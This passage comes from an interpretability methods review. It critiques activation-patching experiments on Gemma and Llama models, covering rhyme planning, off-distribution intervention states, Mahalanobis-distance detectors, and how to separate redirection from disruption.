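Gemma-3-27B computed the copied state on a real prompt, but the patch puts it in an unnatural combination. The line break now has a state from the line ending in "fear", while the last word still has its state from "fright", and no ordinary couplet produces both. The experiment therefore measures which position prevails when the two conflict, not how much each contributes when they agree.

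Two other results suggest that the model does normally use information at the break. When Ma and Rui patched the last word after layer 30, the break kept its own state, and the rhyme mostly stayed with the target. The second line could have picked up the target's rhyme from the last word in lower layers, but patching the break usually overrode anything picked up that way. In Maar and colleagues' blocking experiment, which removed information without introducing a conflict, the second line led up to its rhyme best when the model could attend to both positions.

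Artificial vectors are more prone to this problem than copied states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examined three ways of altering states: adding an average difference, reconstructing the state with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. It compared the altered states with natural ones by earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest amount of movement that turns one cloud of points into the other. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. The interventions still produced the expected behaviour with high accuracy, so checking the outputs would not have revealed the difference. Hanna and Ameisen's steering probably moves states even further from natural ones, since it multiplies some features by −3 and others by 7.

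An unusual state can be harmless if the unusual part does not affect later layers, but it is hard to tell these cases from harmful ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) scores detection methods on test cases where the harmful interventions are already known.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a simple detector based on the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

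where h is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural activations at the same component. The library flags an activation if D is above 2, and classifies it as harmful if the patch also has at least a tenth of the effect of switching the whole input.

Neither rule is convincing for high-dimensional states. If natural states follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, the average of D² is d, so a typical natural state with 512 dimensions has a D of about 22.6. Without rescaling, a threshold of 2 would flag almost all natural states. The second rule can't separate a genuine transfer from a false one, because both have large effects. For a whole-state patch, measuring D at the patched site is pointless, since the state there is natural by construction. Measuring D at later layers and positions and comparing it with unpatched runs would be more useful.

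### Disruption without redirection

Jacopin's study also includes a patch that had a large effect but not the predicted one. He replaced the state at the last position of a prompt in Gemma 2 2B with the state from a prompt that should lead to a different rhyme. The logit of the model's original top answer fell by 9.72, but the intended word never became the top answer.

Because this and five other methods failed, Jacopin concluded that residual-stream methods can't detect rhyme planning in this model. He says they failed because the intended word started about 25 logits behind, counting only top answers hides smaller gains, and none of the methods suppressed the old rhyme.

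The last of these reasons doesn't fit a whole-state patch, which removes everything the target had at that position. If the source run gives the intended word, the hit rate for this patch cannot be zero after the last layer. A hit rate of zero therefore means that the source prompts did not reliably produce that word, the patches stopped at earlier layers, or there was an error in the procedure.

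The broader conclusion doesn't hold either, because ordinary patching can evidently redirect small models if the patch is at the right position. Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line and redirected 78% of completions in Gemma-3-4B and 59% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

A fall of 9.72 logits shows that the patched position matters to the output, which we already know for the position that makes the prediction. To count as a transfer, the patch must also help the source's answer. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* reports a case where a failed patch looks better than a successful one if only the wrong answer is measured. In Gemma-2-2B, the successful three-position patch lowered the logit of the wrong, "tiny"-type answers by 3.72 and left the right answer almost unchanged (+0.17). When the state at "big" came from a different item, the wrong answer fell by 6.02, but the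 right answer fell by 8.04. The right answer's fall is partly expected, because the other item usually had a different word in place of "big".

Accuracy can help distinguish redirection from disruption if the experiment predicts a specific wrong answer. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, the unpatched model answered correctly about 92% of the time. The table compares the drop in accuracy from each patch with the predicted letter's lead over the average of the other wrong letters, both in percentage points.

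| Layer patched | Lead of the predicted letter | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 11 | 11 |
| 39 | 37 | 37 |
| 42 | 37 | 39 |
| 45 | 23 | 47 |
| 48 to 57 | 14 to 28 | 71 to 75 |

Up to layer 42, the patch replaced almost every right answer it removed with the predicted wrong one. A successful patch has to replace right answers, so the low accuracy at layers 39 and 42 (about 55%) is not in itself a sign of damage, though the paper treats it as a reason for caution. From layer 45 on, a growing share of the removed answers were replaced by letters that the hypothesis did not predict. Some of these are probably the letter that the source's own table gives, since a late state may already contain the source's finished answer.
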